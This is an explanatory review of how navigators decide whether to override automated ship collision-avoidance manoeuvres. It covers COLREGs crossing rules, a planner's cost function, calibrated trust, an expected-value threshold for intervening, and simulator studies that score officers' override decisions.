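# Human overrides of automated ship manoeuvres and calibrated trust in decision aids

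## Supervised ship autonomy and the meaning of calibrated trust

In supervised ship autonomy, software navigates a ship while a person on the bridge or in a control centre ashore watches it, approves its plans and can take control. The ship's collision-avoidance system detects a risk of collision and plans a change of course or speed. An override occurs when a navigator replaces or stops a manoeuvre that the system has proposed or begun. Some overrides prevent accidents, but others are needless because the original manoeuvre would have been safe. An override can also be missed, when a manoeuvre is unsafe and nobody steps in soon enough. To avoid both errors, a navigator has to trust the system about as much as its abilities in that situation warrant. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this calibrated trust.

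Ships that navigate themselves under human supervision are in commercial service in 2026, including some Japanese vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate to some degree without human interaction. The IMO (2026) announced the first global safety code for such ships in May.

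Part of the case for autonomous ships rests on human error. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cite estimates that it accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions, but these estimates leave out the collisions that people averted. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, expect automated collision avoidance to depend on human supervision for the foreseeable future.

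### Who decides, and from where

A decision aid recommends an action or gives a warning and leaves the choice to a person. For example, a bridge display may flag an approaching ship and suggest a turn, but the officer still has to turn the ship. Under supervised autonomy, the software steers, and the person's role is limited to watching, approving and intervening.

The supervisor may also sit ashore. Zhang and colleagues separate remote control, in which an operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. They divide remote supervision into two roles. A backup operator assesses incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system signals that help is needed. This difference affects overrides because an operator who waits for a signal will miss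 any unsafe manoeuvre that the software does not flag.

The IMO sorts MASS into four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree 1: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers aboard who operate and control the ship.
- Degree 2: remote control from another location, with seafarers aboard.
- Degree 3: remote control, with nobody aboard.
- Degree 4: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

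The IMO drew up these widely used degrees to review how its existing conventions would apply to such ships. They have no mandatory status, as the marine insurer West P&I points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. They also combine where the people are with who makes the decisions. A ship that plans and carries out its own manoeuvres while an officer on the bridge watches has the crew of degree 1 and much of the software of degree 4. Human involvement can also change within one voyage. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ship that crosses open sea almost without human intervention and then needs close oversight on the approach to port. The degree on a ship's papers is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge of a particular encounter.

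### The rules of an encounter

Two power-driven ships are each making 12 knots in clear weather. One is heading north. The other is heading west, 5.7 nautical miles away and 45 degrees off the northbound ship's starboard (right-hand) bow. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes. Until then, the compass bearing from each ship to the other will stay constant, which is the classic sign of collision risk.

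The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) determine which vessel must give way. The wording here follows the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The northbound ship is therefore the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action to keep well clear.

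Rule 8 covers how a ship should act to avoid a collision. A change of course or speed should be made in ample time and be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar, and navigators should avoid a series of small changes. With enough sea room, changing course alone may work best. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the navigator must keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is past and clear. A ship that needs more time must slow down or stop.

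The westbound ship is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17 sets out its duties in three stages. At first it must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre on its own once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to do what the rules require. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help avoid one. If it acts at the second stage in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on its own port side, since a give-way vessel that belatedly turns to starboard would be heading the same way.

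The second stage depends on a judgement about somebody else's intentions, and the rule gives no distance or time for making it. CHIRP, a British charity that publishes confidential safety reports from seafarers, describes a container ship whose master correctly told an officer on another vessel that the officer was breaking Rule 15. The master then altered speed slightly. CHIRP's advisers thought that the other ship was unlikely to detect so small a change and that the master himself risked breaching Rule 17.

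The other two kinds of meeting are overtaking and head-on. Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam (the line straight out from its side), and it must keep clear until it is well past. Under Rule 14, two power-driven ships that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses must both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. A navigator who is unsure whether either situation exists must assume that it does. Rules 13 to 17 apply only when the ships can see each other, and a separate rule covers fog.

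The COLREGs were written for people and contain few numbers, which *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant With COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* identifies as a central difficulty in programming them. For example, they don't specify how many degrees count as "nearly opposite". *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes that earlier studies set the limit at 15 degrees or at 5, and itself uses 5. One program would therefore treat a ship 10 degrees off the line as head-on traffic, while another would treat it as crossing traffic. In a head-on meeting both ships should turn, but in a crossing only one should, and the other should hold its course and speed. The rule says to assume a head-on meeting when in doubt, but a fixed threshold leaves no doubtful cases, so this instruction never applies. People also have trouble interpreting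 the rules. In a UK Supreme Court judgment nearly half a century after the regulations appeared, Briggs and Hamblen had to address two questions about what the crossing rules mean.

### One encounter through the planner

The northbound ship now has a collision-avoidance system, a planner that simulates many manoeuvres and picks the one with the best score. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro proposed this design in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), and Jose and colleagues used a version of it in their work on supervision.

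Radar, cameras, laser sensors and the radio identification signals that larger ships transmit first give the position and velocity of each nearby vessel. The software can then compute the closest point of approach, the smallest distance two ships will reach if both continue as predicted, and the time at which they will reach it. In the example these are zero miles and 20 minutes. Some systems do little more than this. The simple one in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) ranks ships by closest approach and closing speed, then responds to the most dangerous with half throttle and a fixed-angle turn to starboard.

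Next the planner predicts where each ship will go. In its basic form it extends the ship's present course and speed in a straight line. Johansen and colleagues say this is good enough in many cases but potentially dangerous in others. It fails, for instance, when another ship turns to obey the COLREGs. They therefore test each manoeuvre against extra predictions, in which the other ship moves 1 metre per second faster or slower, or heads 3 degrees to either side of its present course. In one crowded simulation the basic planner steered the ship through the traffic. With four extra predictions for each vessel, it stopped the ship and waited for the others to pass.

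The candidate manoeuvres come from a short menu: thirteen course offsets, in steps of 15 degrees from 90 to port to 90 to starboard, combined with four engine commands (keep speed, slow ahead, stop, full astern). That makes 52, one of which is to carry on as before. The planner simulates the ship's motion under each, with wind and current, and gives every resulting trajectory a cost. In the notation of Jose and colleagues, where S is the situation, τ a trajectory and T the set of candidates, the chosen trajectory is

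τ⋆ = arg min φ(S, τ), for τ in T, with φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + f₇(S, τ)

In words: add up seven costs for each trajectory and take the one with the lowest total.

| Cost term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| f₁ Collision risk | Passing too close to moving vessels |
| f₂ COLREGs compliance | Breaking a rule |
| f₃ Transition | Switching between ways of behaving towards another ship under the rules |
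| f₄ Speed deviation | Departing from the autopilot's reference speed |
| f₅ Course deviation | Departing from the autopilot's reference course |
| f₆ Speed variation | Changing speed from the previous decision |
| f₇ Course variation | Changing course from the previous decision |

The original version by Johansen and colleagues also has a term for running aground, and their formula shows how the collision term behaves. The risk is zero as long as the other ship stays beyond a set safe distance D. Inside it, with typical settings,

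R = (D / d)⁴ / Δt

where d is the predicted distance and Δt the time until the ships reach it. Halving the distance multiplies the risk by sixteen, and halving the time doubles it. The planner then multiplies R by the square of the ships' relative speed, because a fast collision does more damage. It adds a penalty for any breach of Rule 14 or 15, and keeps only the worst value over all ships and all moments. A trajectory that passes three ships uncomfortably close can therefore score no worse on this part than one that passes a single ship equally close. An officer might not rank the two as equals.

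In the example, a turn of 15 degrees to starboard increases the distance at closest approach from zero to about 0.7 miles, 30 degrees to 1.5 miles and 60 degrees to 2.8, ignoring the time the ship takes to turn. A turn of 30 degrees to port also gives 1.5 miles, but it takes the ship across the other's bow. On collision risk alone, the port turn is better than the 30-degree starboard turn. The ships approach each other at 12 knots instead of 21 and are closest after 27 minutes instead of 16, so if 1.5 miles lies inside the safe distance, the port turn has the lower collision cost. The COLREGs penalty and a heavier penalty on course changes to port together rule it out. The manoeuvre shown on the screen therefore depends on weights that somebody chose. Johansen and colleagues call that choice critically important, and add that tuning takes time because the parameters are not fully independent.

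The planner's weights and thresholds can produce manoeuvres that look wrong from the bridge. In one head-on simulation, the planner turned the ship to port, although Rule 14 prescribes a turn to starboard. The other vessel was still beyond the distance at which the planner was set to apply the COLREGs, and turning to port kept the ship closer to its route and away from shallow water.

In the setup that Jose and colleagues study, the system alerts the supervisor and proposes a trajectory, and the supervisor either approves it or takes over the vessel. The display shows the proposed track on a map next to the original route and one alternative, with a line of text on why the proposal scored better (a contrastive explanation). After approval, the ship follows the first five seconds of the plan, and the planner runs again with fresh data. Four experienced deck officers each judged four proposals,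 and they rejected four of the sixteen. They were watching videos that they could pause and rewind, of encounters in which the system had perfect data on every ship's position, so the proportion does not indicate how often officers would override the system at sea.

An officer who declines a proposal may be objecting to any step in this chain. The sensors may have missed a boat, the weights may allow a closer pass than the officer likes, or the officer may think that the westbound ship will not go straight on. This last case blurs the distinction between distrust of the system and doubt about another vessel, which is important to the study of overrides. The straight-line forecast is part of the system, so an officer who doubts that the other ship will hold its course also doubts the forecast. The two problems still need different remedies, because better software may resolve an objection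 to the weights, but only the people on the other ship know what they intend to do.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and its bearing on machines, provides the standard definition of trust. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because someone who can foresee exactly what a machine will do, or who has nothing at stake, does not need to trust it.

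Researchers had variously defined trust as a belief, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. To clear up this confusion, Lee and See defined it as an attitude. They used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance, or leaving a task to the system, is the behaviour. Maritime writers do not always follow this definition. Song and colleagues define human trust in MASS as a belief in the system's capability, which places it one step earlier in the sequence.

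Because attitude and behaviour can differ, the number of times navigators override a system does not measure how much they trust it. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator may trust the automation and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a tired officer with three other jobs may leave the steering to a system that he or she rather distrusts.

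Reliance can also mean not checking while the system gives no alert. Compliance means acting on a recommendation or warning when one comes. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer has tested the two separately. An officer complies by approving a proposed turn, and relies by doing paperwork between proposals on the assumption that no alert means no danger. The same officer can comply often but rely little, or the reverse.

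Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as its record in past encounters. Process is how it works, which here means its predictions and cost function. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An officer who trusts the system only because it has performed well bases that trust on performance alone, and Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. An officer who also knows that the planner assumes straight-line motion has a reason to trust it less when a fishing boat is zigzagging ahead, even before anything goes wrong.

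### When trust fits the system

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined terms for describing how people rely on automation and how that reliance goes wrong. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Giving one supervisor more ships than anyone could watch might be an example of abuse.

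Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

They connect these failures to trust through calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, may lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, may lead to disuse. Applying this idea to a single encounter gives four cases.

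| | System can handle the encounter | System cannot handle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Navigator trusts it** | Calibrated trust: the manoeuvre goes ahead | Overtrust: danger of a missed override |
| **Navigator does not trust it** | Distrust: danger of a needless override | Calibrated trust: the navigator takes over |

The table is a simplification, because trust and capability both come in degrees, and because a navigator with well-calibrated trust can still override needlessly when in doubt about the other ship. The table also shows that more trust is not an improvement in itself. A training course that made every officer more willing to approve manoeuvres would move people up from the bottom row in both columns, leading to fewer needless overrides but more missed ones.

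Trust also needs to be calibrated to each setting, not only on average. Suppose a system safely handles 99 encounters in 100 on the open sea, 90 along the coast and 60 in a port approach, and an officer expects 83 everywhere. Given equal time in each, the officer's expectation matches the average but is too low at sea and along the coast, and far too high near port. Lee and See would say that this officer's trust has poor resolution, meaning that a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.

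Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, an officer may trust the planner to find a lawful turn around a large ship that broadcasts its position, but have little trust in the same system's ability to detect a kayak. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as capability changes, falling when rain clutters the radar and recovering when the rain passes. This is hard for the officer, who can follow such changes only if the display shows them or training has taught the officer to expect them.

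## Deciding whether to override, and how the decision is scored

An officer with well-calibrated trust must still decide whether to override each manoeuvre the system proposes. Suppose the officer correctly believes that a plan has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Taking over may be the right decision even though the plan is probably safe, because a collision is far worse than an unnecessary turn.

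### The threshold for stepping in

Let p be the probability that the manoeuvre is unsafe, given what the officer can see and knows about the system. B is the benefit of a needed override, or the harm that it prevents. C is the cost of a needless one, such as lost time, extra fuel or confusion on nearby ships. If leaving the system alone counts as zero, an override has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C

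The officer should intervene when this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If B is 20 and C is 1, it is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The officer with a 10 per cent doubt should therefore take over, even though nine in ten such overrides will be needless.

| Benefit of a needed override ÷ cost of a needless one | Intervene if the chance of an unsafe manoeuvre exceeds |
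|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The formula is useful for judging overrides afterwards, even though nobody calculates it on the bridge or knows B and C exactly. It shows that an officer with good judgement can still make many needless overrides. At a ratio of 20, an officer can make up to 20 needless overrides for each needed one before they do more harm than good.

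B depends on whether the officer's own manoeuvre works. If a takeover in the time remaining would save the ship only half the time, B falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. C must include any danger the override creates. If one needless override in ten caused as much harm as a needed one prevents, C would rise from 1 to 3 and the threshold to 13 per cent. An officer who is slow or clumsy at the controls should therefore intervene less readily than a skilled officer with the same doubts.

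The officer can also wait. Another minute of radar data may show whether the other ship is turning, but waiting leaves less room to manoeuvre, so B shrinks as p becomes clearer. If the officer waits to be certain, it may be too late to act.

Employers can also influence the decision to override. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration planned to introduce automated ferries, monitored from shore, on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing in autumn 2026. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, the operator must log every manual override and may face penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if it misses its automation targets. From 2027, at least 10 per cent of departures, and five consecutive days, must run without human intervention, rising to 80 per cent and 20 days by 2034. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who studies bridge officers'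 trust in automation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, expects crews to act when danger is clear, but warns that sanctions may make them more reluctant to take control in uncertain situations.

The contract counts needed overrides as well as needless ones, so a penalty K discourages both, and the threshold for an officer who feels the penalty becomes (C + K) / (B + C). With B at 20, C at 1 and K at 4, it rises from about 5 to 24 per cent. The officer with a 10 per cent doubt now leaves the system alone, although the danger to the passengers has not changed. If an override restarts the count of consecutive days, the pressure not to override will also be greatest near the end of a long run.

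### Fifty-six supervised encounters

The threshold is of little use to officers who can't tell a safe manoeuvre from an unsafe one. The Norwegian team of Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) tested this ability in a ship's bridge simulator in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*. The seven participants were deck officer students in their senior year, each with at least two years at sea. The researchers told the students that they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. The students knew where the ships were but had no details of the traffic around each one. When the software flagged a plan for a person to check, the student went to the simulated bridge to deal with that ship.

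In 2024 two members of the team published an analysis that scores the officers' decisions in what is evidently the same experiment. The ship was an easily manoeuvred 80-metre container vessel in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway. Coastal ferries cross that part of the fjord, which is three to four nautical miles wide, every half hour in each direction. The researchers chose eight challenging situations from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. Several of the eight had originally involved departures from the COLREGs. Each officer faced all eight in random order, for a total of 56 runs.

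The ship had no working collision-avoidance system. An experienced navigator had planned every manoeuvre beforehand, though the officers didn't know this. An electronic chart showed the original route as a solid line and the proposed one as a dotted red line, with no explanation. The officers also had radar and a view from the bridge. One to two minutes after the alert, the autopilot would begin the proposed manoeuvre unless the officer intervened. In some encounters the proposal was to keep the present course and speed.

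In the first scenario, for example, the officer's ship had to give way to a northbound vessel on its starboard side. Another vessel was approaching from port and had to give way to the officer's ship, while a third, westbound, posed no risk. The system's plan to pass behind the northbound vessel complied with the COLREGs, so the right decision was not to override it.

Three experts independently assessed the encounters, and their verdicts served as the right answers. The researchers' method allows such experts to replay each encounter and excludes any on which they disagree about the need to intervene. In four of the eight scenarios, the officer should have intervened. Madsen and colleagues note that none of the automated plans in these four would have caused a collision, but that better solutions existed. A "needed" override in this experiment therefore often improved on a mediocre plan,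 and its benefit may have been much less than 20 times the harm of a needless one.

### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Each run had one of four outcomes.

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer intervenes in time** | True positive (TP): needed override | False positive (FP): needless override |
| **Officer does not** | False negative (FN): missed override | True negative (TN): system rightly left alone |

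The analysis combines the counts into three scores:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Sensitivity is the share of needed overrides that the officers made, and specificity is the share of unneeded overrides that they avoided. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The number of unneeded overrides that the officers as a group made happened to equal the number of needed ones they missed, so their overall sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were the same.

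That shared figure was at most 75 per cent. Five officers overrode needlessly in the fifth scenario, and one officer must have done so at least twice in other scenarios. Officers therefore made at least seven errors in the 28 runs where no override was needed. Because the figure was the same for both kinds of run, they also missed at least seven overrides in the other 28.

Scores varied greatly between scenarios. In the eighth, all seven officers were right to intervene. In the fifth, the experts thought the officers should leave the system alone, but only two did, for an accuracy of 29 per cent. That scenario included a ferry that gave way when the rules required it to stand on, which may help explain the low score. The officers generally did well in simple traffic and worse in complex traffic.

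The officers also differed from one another. Officer 1 intervened in all four scenarios where it was necessary and in three of the four where it was not, which gives a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. Officer 4 intervened only twice. At least one of these overrides was right, because everyone correctly intervened in the eighth scenario, but Officer 4 must have missed at least two of the four that were needed. The table compares these officers with two people who ignore the traffic altogether.

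| | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 7 of 8 | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Officer 4 | 2 of 8 | 25% or 50% | 75% or 100% | 50% or 75% |
| Someone who always intervenes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Someone who never intervenes | 0 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Officer 1's perfect sensitivity is less impressive given that anyone who always intervenes would also achieve it. Officer 1 intervened in every run but one, and that run is the only sign that this officer could tell good plans from bad ones. Officer 7 had the highest accuracy, with high sensitivity and specificity.

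Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it can rank officers wrongly. Suppose Officer 4 achieved the better of the two possible results, an accuracy of 75 per cent against Officer 1's 63. With B at 20 and C at 1, Officer 1's three needless overrides lost 3, while Officer 4's two missed ones lost 40. Officer 1 was by far the safer supervisor, despite the lower accuracy. If a needed override gained only as much as a needless one lost, which is conceivable when plans were merely poor, Officer 4 did better. The researchers lean towards the view that missed overrides are worse than needless ones, and suggest that sensitivity may matter most.

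### Why the officers intervened

Several officers who overrode needlessly said afterwards that they had wanted to manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The system was going to wait for up to two minutes, and they saw no reason to wait. In the questionnaire that Madsen and colleagues report, two officers likewise wrote that the system should start its manoeuvre sooner. One intervention came only 15 seconds after the alert.

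An officer who turns to starboard a minute before the system would have changes only the timing of its plan, and Rule 8 favours early action. The scoring still counts this as a false positive, the same as an override by an officer who misread the traffic. Some of the needless overrides therefore occurred because officers had no way to approve the plan and start it at once. A fairer score would count changes of timing separately.

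The officers also tended to take control when they couldn't see what a plan was meant to achieve, and five of them told Madsen and colleagues that plans were much harder to follow when the system was dealing with more than one ship. In one encounter, two vessels were approaching from starboard. The plan was to pass behind the first and only then turn to port, to leave more room for the second, but it looked like a plan to turn to port and cross ahead of both. The experts considered the actual plan sub-optimal, so an officer could have misunderstood it and still been right to override it.

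After the runs, the officers rated how well they had understood the reasoning behind the proposals. The ratings ranged from 21 to 78 per cent and showed no clear relation to accuracy or to how often an officer intervened. This finding is compatible with the tendency to override puzzling plans, because it compares officers rather than plans. A plan that is hard to read may prompt more overrides from everyone, even though an officer's general feeling of understanding is a poor guide to that officer's skill.

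The fifth scenario gives a more worrying example of misplaced confidence. In two of its five needless overrides, the officer's own manoeuvre led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships come dangerously near each other. C was then more than a little time and fuel, because the officers had replaced a sound manoeuvre with a dangerous one. When interviewed, they were unaware of this and thought that they had understood the traffic and acted adequately, so they couldn't learn from the mistake.

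### If the system errs once in a hundred encounters

The proposals were bad in half of the scenarios, and a ship with such a poor system would hardly be in service. To see how the same officers would fare with a better one, suppose that it proposes an unsafe manoeuvre in one of every 100 encounters that it flags. Let π be this error rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an override is needed:

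P(unsafe | override) = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

With sensitivity and specificity both at 75 per cent, the most that the results allow for the group as a whole, this is

(0.75 × 0.01) / (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99) = 0.029

Only about 3 per cent of the overrides would be needed. The reason is easier to see if we count encounters.

| In 10,000 encounters | Officer overrides | Officer leaves the system alone |
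|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe manoeuvres | 75 | 25 |
| 9,900 safe manoeuvres | 2,475 | 7,425 |

The officers are as good at their job as they were in the simulator, but safe manoeuvres are now so common that even a modest rate of wrongly overriding them leads to more wrong overrides than correct ones. With the same scores, three in four overrides would be correct in the experiment, where half the plans were bad. If one plan in ten were bad, one in four would be correct.

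These supervisors make 33 needless overrides for each needed one. As the threshold showed, overriding can be worthwhile even when most overrides are needless. But with B at 20 and C at 1, the 75 needed overrides bring a benefit of 1,500 and the needless ones a loss of 2,475, so the ship would be better off without these supervisors. They become worthwhile once the benefit of a needed override is more than 33 times the loss from a needless one. This is plausible if unsafe manoeuvres lead to sinkings, but much less so if most of them only bring ships uncomfortably close together. For most overrides to be needed, specificity would have to exceed 99 per cent at the same sensitivity.

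Real officers would probably do better than this. The researchers chose difficult encounters, and most of a voyage is simpler. Officers would also adjust to the system's record, as they should. Suppose an odd-looking turn appears in 60 per cent of unsafe plans and 5 per cent of safe ones. When half of all plans are unsafe, an officer who sees it should be 92 per cent sure that the plan is unsafe. When one plan in 100 is unsafe, the officer should be only 11 per cent sure. This is still above the 5 per cent threshold, so the officer should take over. If the turn instead appeared in 20 per cent of safe plans, the figure would be 3 per cent, and the officer should leave the system alone.

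An officer who adjusts in this way will override less often, which raises specificity but also increases missed overrides. The simulator scores therefore don't apply directly to a ship with a better system. The calculation shows what would happen if officers kept overriding as they did in the experiment.

### Small numbers and disputed answers

Each officer faced only four plans that needed an override and four that did not, so a single decision changes that officer's sensitivity or specificity by 25 percentage points. Officer 1 caught all four bad plans, but someone who catches only half of such plans in the long run would still catch all four one time in 16. The 56 runs are also not independent, because they come from seven people and eight traffic situations. The lack of a significant correlation between understanding and accuracy is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With seven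 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to pass the usual significance test, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

The officers were used to simulators but had never worked with this system. Some may have intervened quickly because they distrusted something new, and others may have assumed the researchers would give them a competent machine. The researchers accept that more experience with it could change the results.

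The experts' verdicts are also open to question. Several manoeuvres are often acceptable in the same traffic, and the COLREGs seldom single out one. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* cites research on the limited reliability of experts' subjective assessments, the usual way of grading navigators in simulators. Using independent experts and excluding disputed cases makes the verdicts more dependable, but the exclusion also removes encounters on which competent people disagree and which an officer at sea would still have to handle. A single verdict can also noticeably change the scores. If the experts had decided that the fifth scenario called for an intervention, its accuracy would have risen from 29 to 71 per cent, and overall accuracy by about five percentage points.

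Later studies have mostly not measured whether override decisions were correct. In the trials by Jose and colleagues, all four officers accepted the proposals in both encounters with a single vessel. Three of the four declined the plan for meeting two vessels head-on, because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departs from the COLREGs. No expert judged whether the officers were right, so neither sensitivity nor specificity can be calculated from their decisions. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested displays on students and licensed navigators in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They measured situation awareness, or how well people grasp what is happening and what will happen next, and noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Such passivity could reduce needless overrides but increase missed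 ones, so it is worth scoring both.

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students, who looked at still images of two encounters and then at an assistant's advice. Respondents generally said that the advice had not changed their intended action. But the advice was always correct, judged by one captain's answers, and most respondents had already reached the expected conclusions themselves, so the survey could not show whether they would notice incorrect advice.

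*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a larger experiment, with 32 participants. Performance was worse when people supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked decision support. Each participant had to deal with two critical events, one that the automation detected and one that the participant had to notice. This design tests how well people take over when they need to, but gives little indication of how often they would do so needlessly. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with 34 navigators on how a system's openness about its workings affects situation awareness, workload and task performance.

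*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares remote operators' decisions with those of an AI collision-avoidance system instead of an expert's. This is cheaper than assembling a panel and gives the same answer every time. However, it is a flawed standard for overrides, because if the system's choice counts as correct, an operator who rightly overrides it loses marks.

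## Overrides caused by distrust of the system

Navigators who distrust an automated manoeuvre may think that the sensors have missed something, that they would have handled the encounter differently, that the timing is wrong, or that the manoeuvre breaks a rule or a local custom. They may also feel that they can't leave a decision to software when they will have to answer for the result. Seafarers voice all of these objections in interviews and surveys, but an officer who complains about a system may still let it steer, and few researchers have recorded what seafarers did when a system proposed a manoeuvre.

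### Nineteen navigators with an advisory system

In November and December 2020, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision aid that the Finnish company Wärtsilä was developing. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports what the navigators who took part said about AIM. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) compares what the navigators planned and did with what AIM advised.

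AIM assumes other ships will keep their course and speed. It shows a preferred change of course or speed and some alternatives, and can play each one forward on the screen. If the navigator accepts a change of course, a track-following autopilot can carry it out. Otherwise nothing happens, and AIM keeps producing new suggestions.

The 19 participants were all Swedish men. Seven were final-year students, and the others included ship's officers, pilots and teachers. Fifteen said beforehand that they felt positive or very positive about decision support for navigation, and nobody felt negative. The participants worked in groups of three, each alone on a simulated bridge, and sailed the ships Alpha, Bravo and Charlie through the same encounter for about 25 minutes in calm, clear weather. The groups sailed three encounters, either with AIM on every bridge or without it, and nobody met the same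 encounter twice. This gave 33 individual runs with AIM and 30 without. Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they planned to do and what they expected the other two ships to do.

The researchers compared 55 of the navigators' plans with AIM's first choice, and 40 (73 per cent) involved the same kind of manoeuvre. This agreement doesn't show that the navigators were following AIM's advice, because only 33 runs had AIM and many of the 55 plans must have come from navigators who couldn't see it.

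Weber and colleagues looked for AIM's influence by comparing navigators' plans with their actions in 29 runs. In 11 runs the navigator departed from the plan and did what AIM suggested, and two were unclear. In the other 16 they saw no influence, which they define as carrying out a plan that none of AIM's suggestions supported. Probably not all 16 were overrides, although that definition implies they were, because so many rejections are hard to reconcile with the 73 per cent agreement. In some of these runs the navigator probably made much the same manoeuvre as AIM suggested, but chose when to make it. Weber and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether AIM was already on when the navigators wrote their plans. If it was, it would have influenced some of the plans, and the comparison would miss that influence.

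### A manoeuvre the navigator would not have made

In the group interviews afterwards, the navigators judged AIM mainly by whether it agreed with them. They were pleased when it did, and one compared it to having a "buddy" on the bridge. When an early suggestion didn't match their own plan, they criticised it strongly, soon disregarded the system and even called it potentially dangerous. They were more tolerant of odd suggestions later if the early ones had matched their plans.

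This is a sensible way for a skilled officer to test an unfamiliar machine, but advice can prevent a mistake only when it differs from the officer's plan, and that is when these navigators were most likely to dismiss it. Some recognised this and said they valued options they hadn't thought of. Aylward and colleagues don't count how many navigators gave up on AIM after an early mismatch, so the link to actual overrides rests on participants' recollections.

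In one such mismatch, Alpha was overtaking Charlie, 2.9 nautical miles away, and meeting Bravo head-on at 12.3 miles, with land to starboard. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port, which only one navigator had considered and which appeared to break Rule 14. It advised Bravo to turn to starboard, as the rule requires. If both ships had followed this advice, they might have ended up in a new crossing situation. Weber and colleagues nevertheless think the port turn could count as good seamanship, because it took Alpha away from land and traffic. They also think the rules may not apply at 12 miles.

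The recorded tracks suggest that most participants relied on Bravo to turn far enough to starboard for Alpha to overtake Charlie on Charlie's port side. Weber and colleagues say that this might also violate the COLREGs, so the navigators were not simply replacing a manoeuvre that broke the rules with one that followed them. Alpha made this passage three times without AIM and four times with it, too few to show whether the system changed how the ships sailed.

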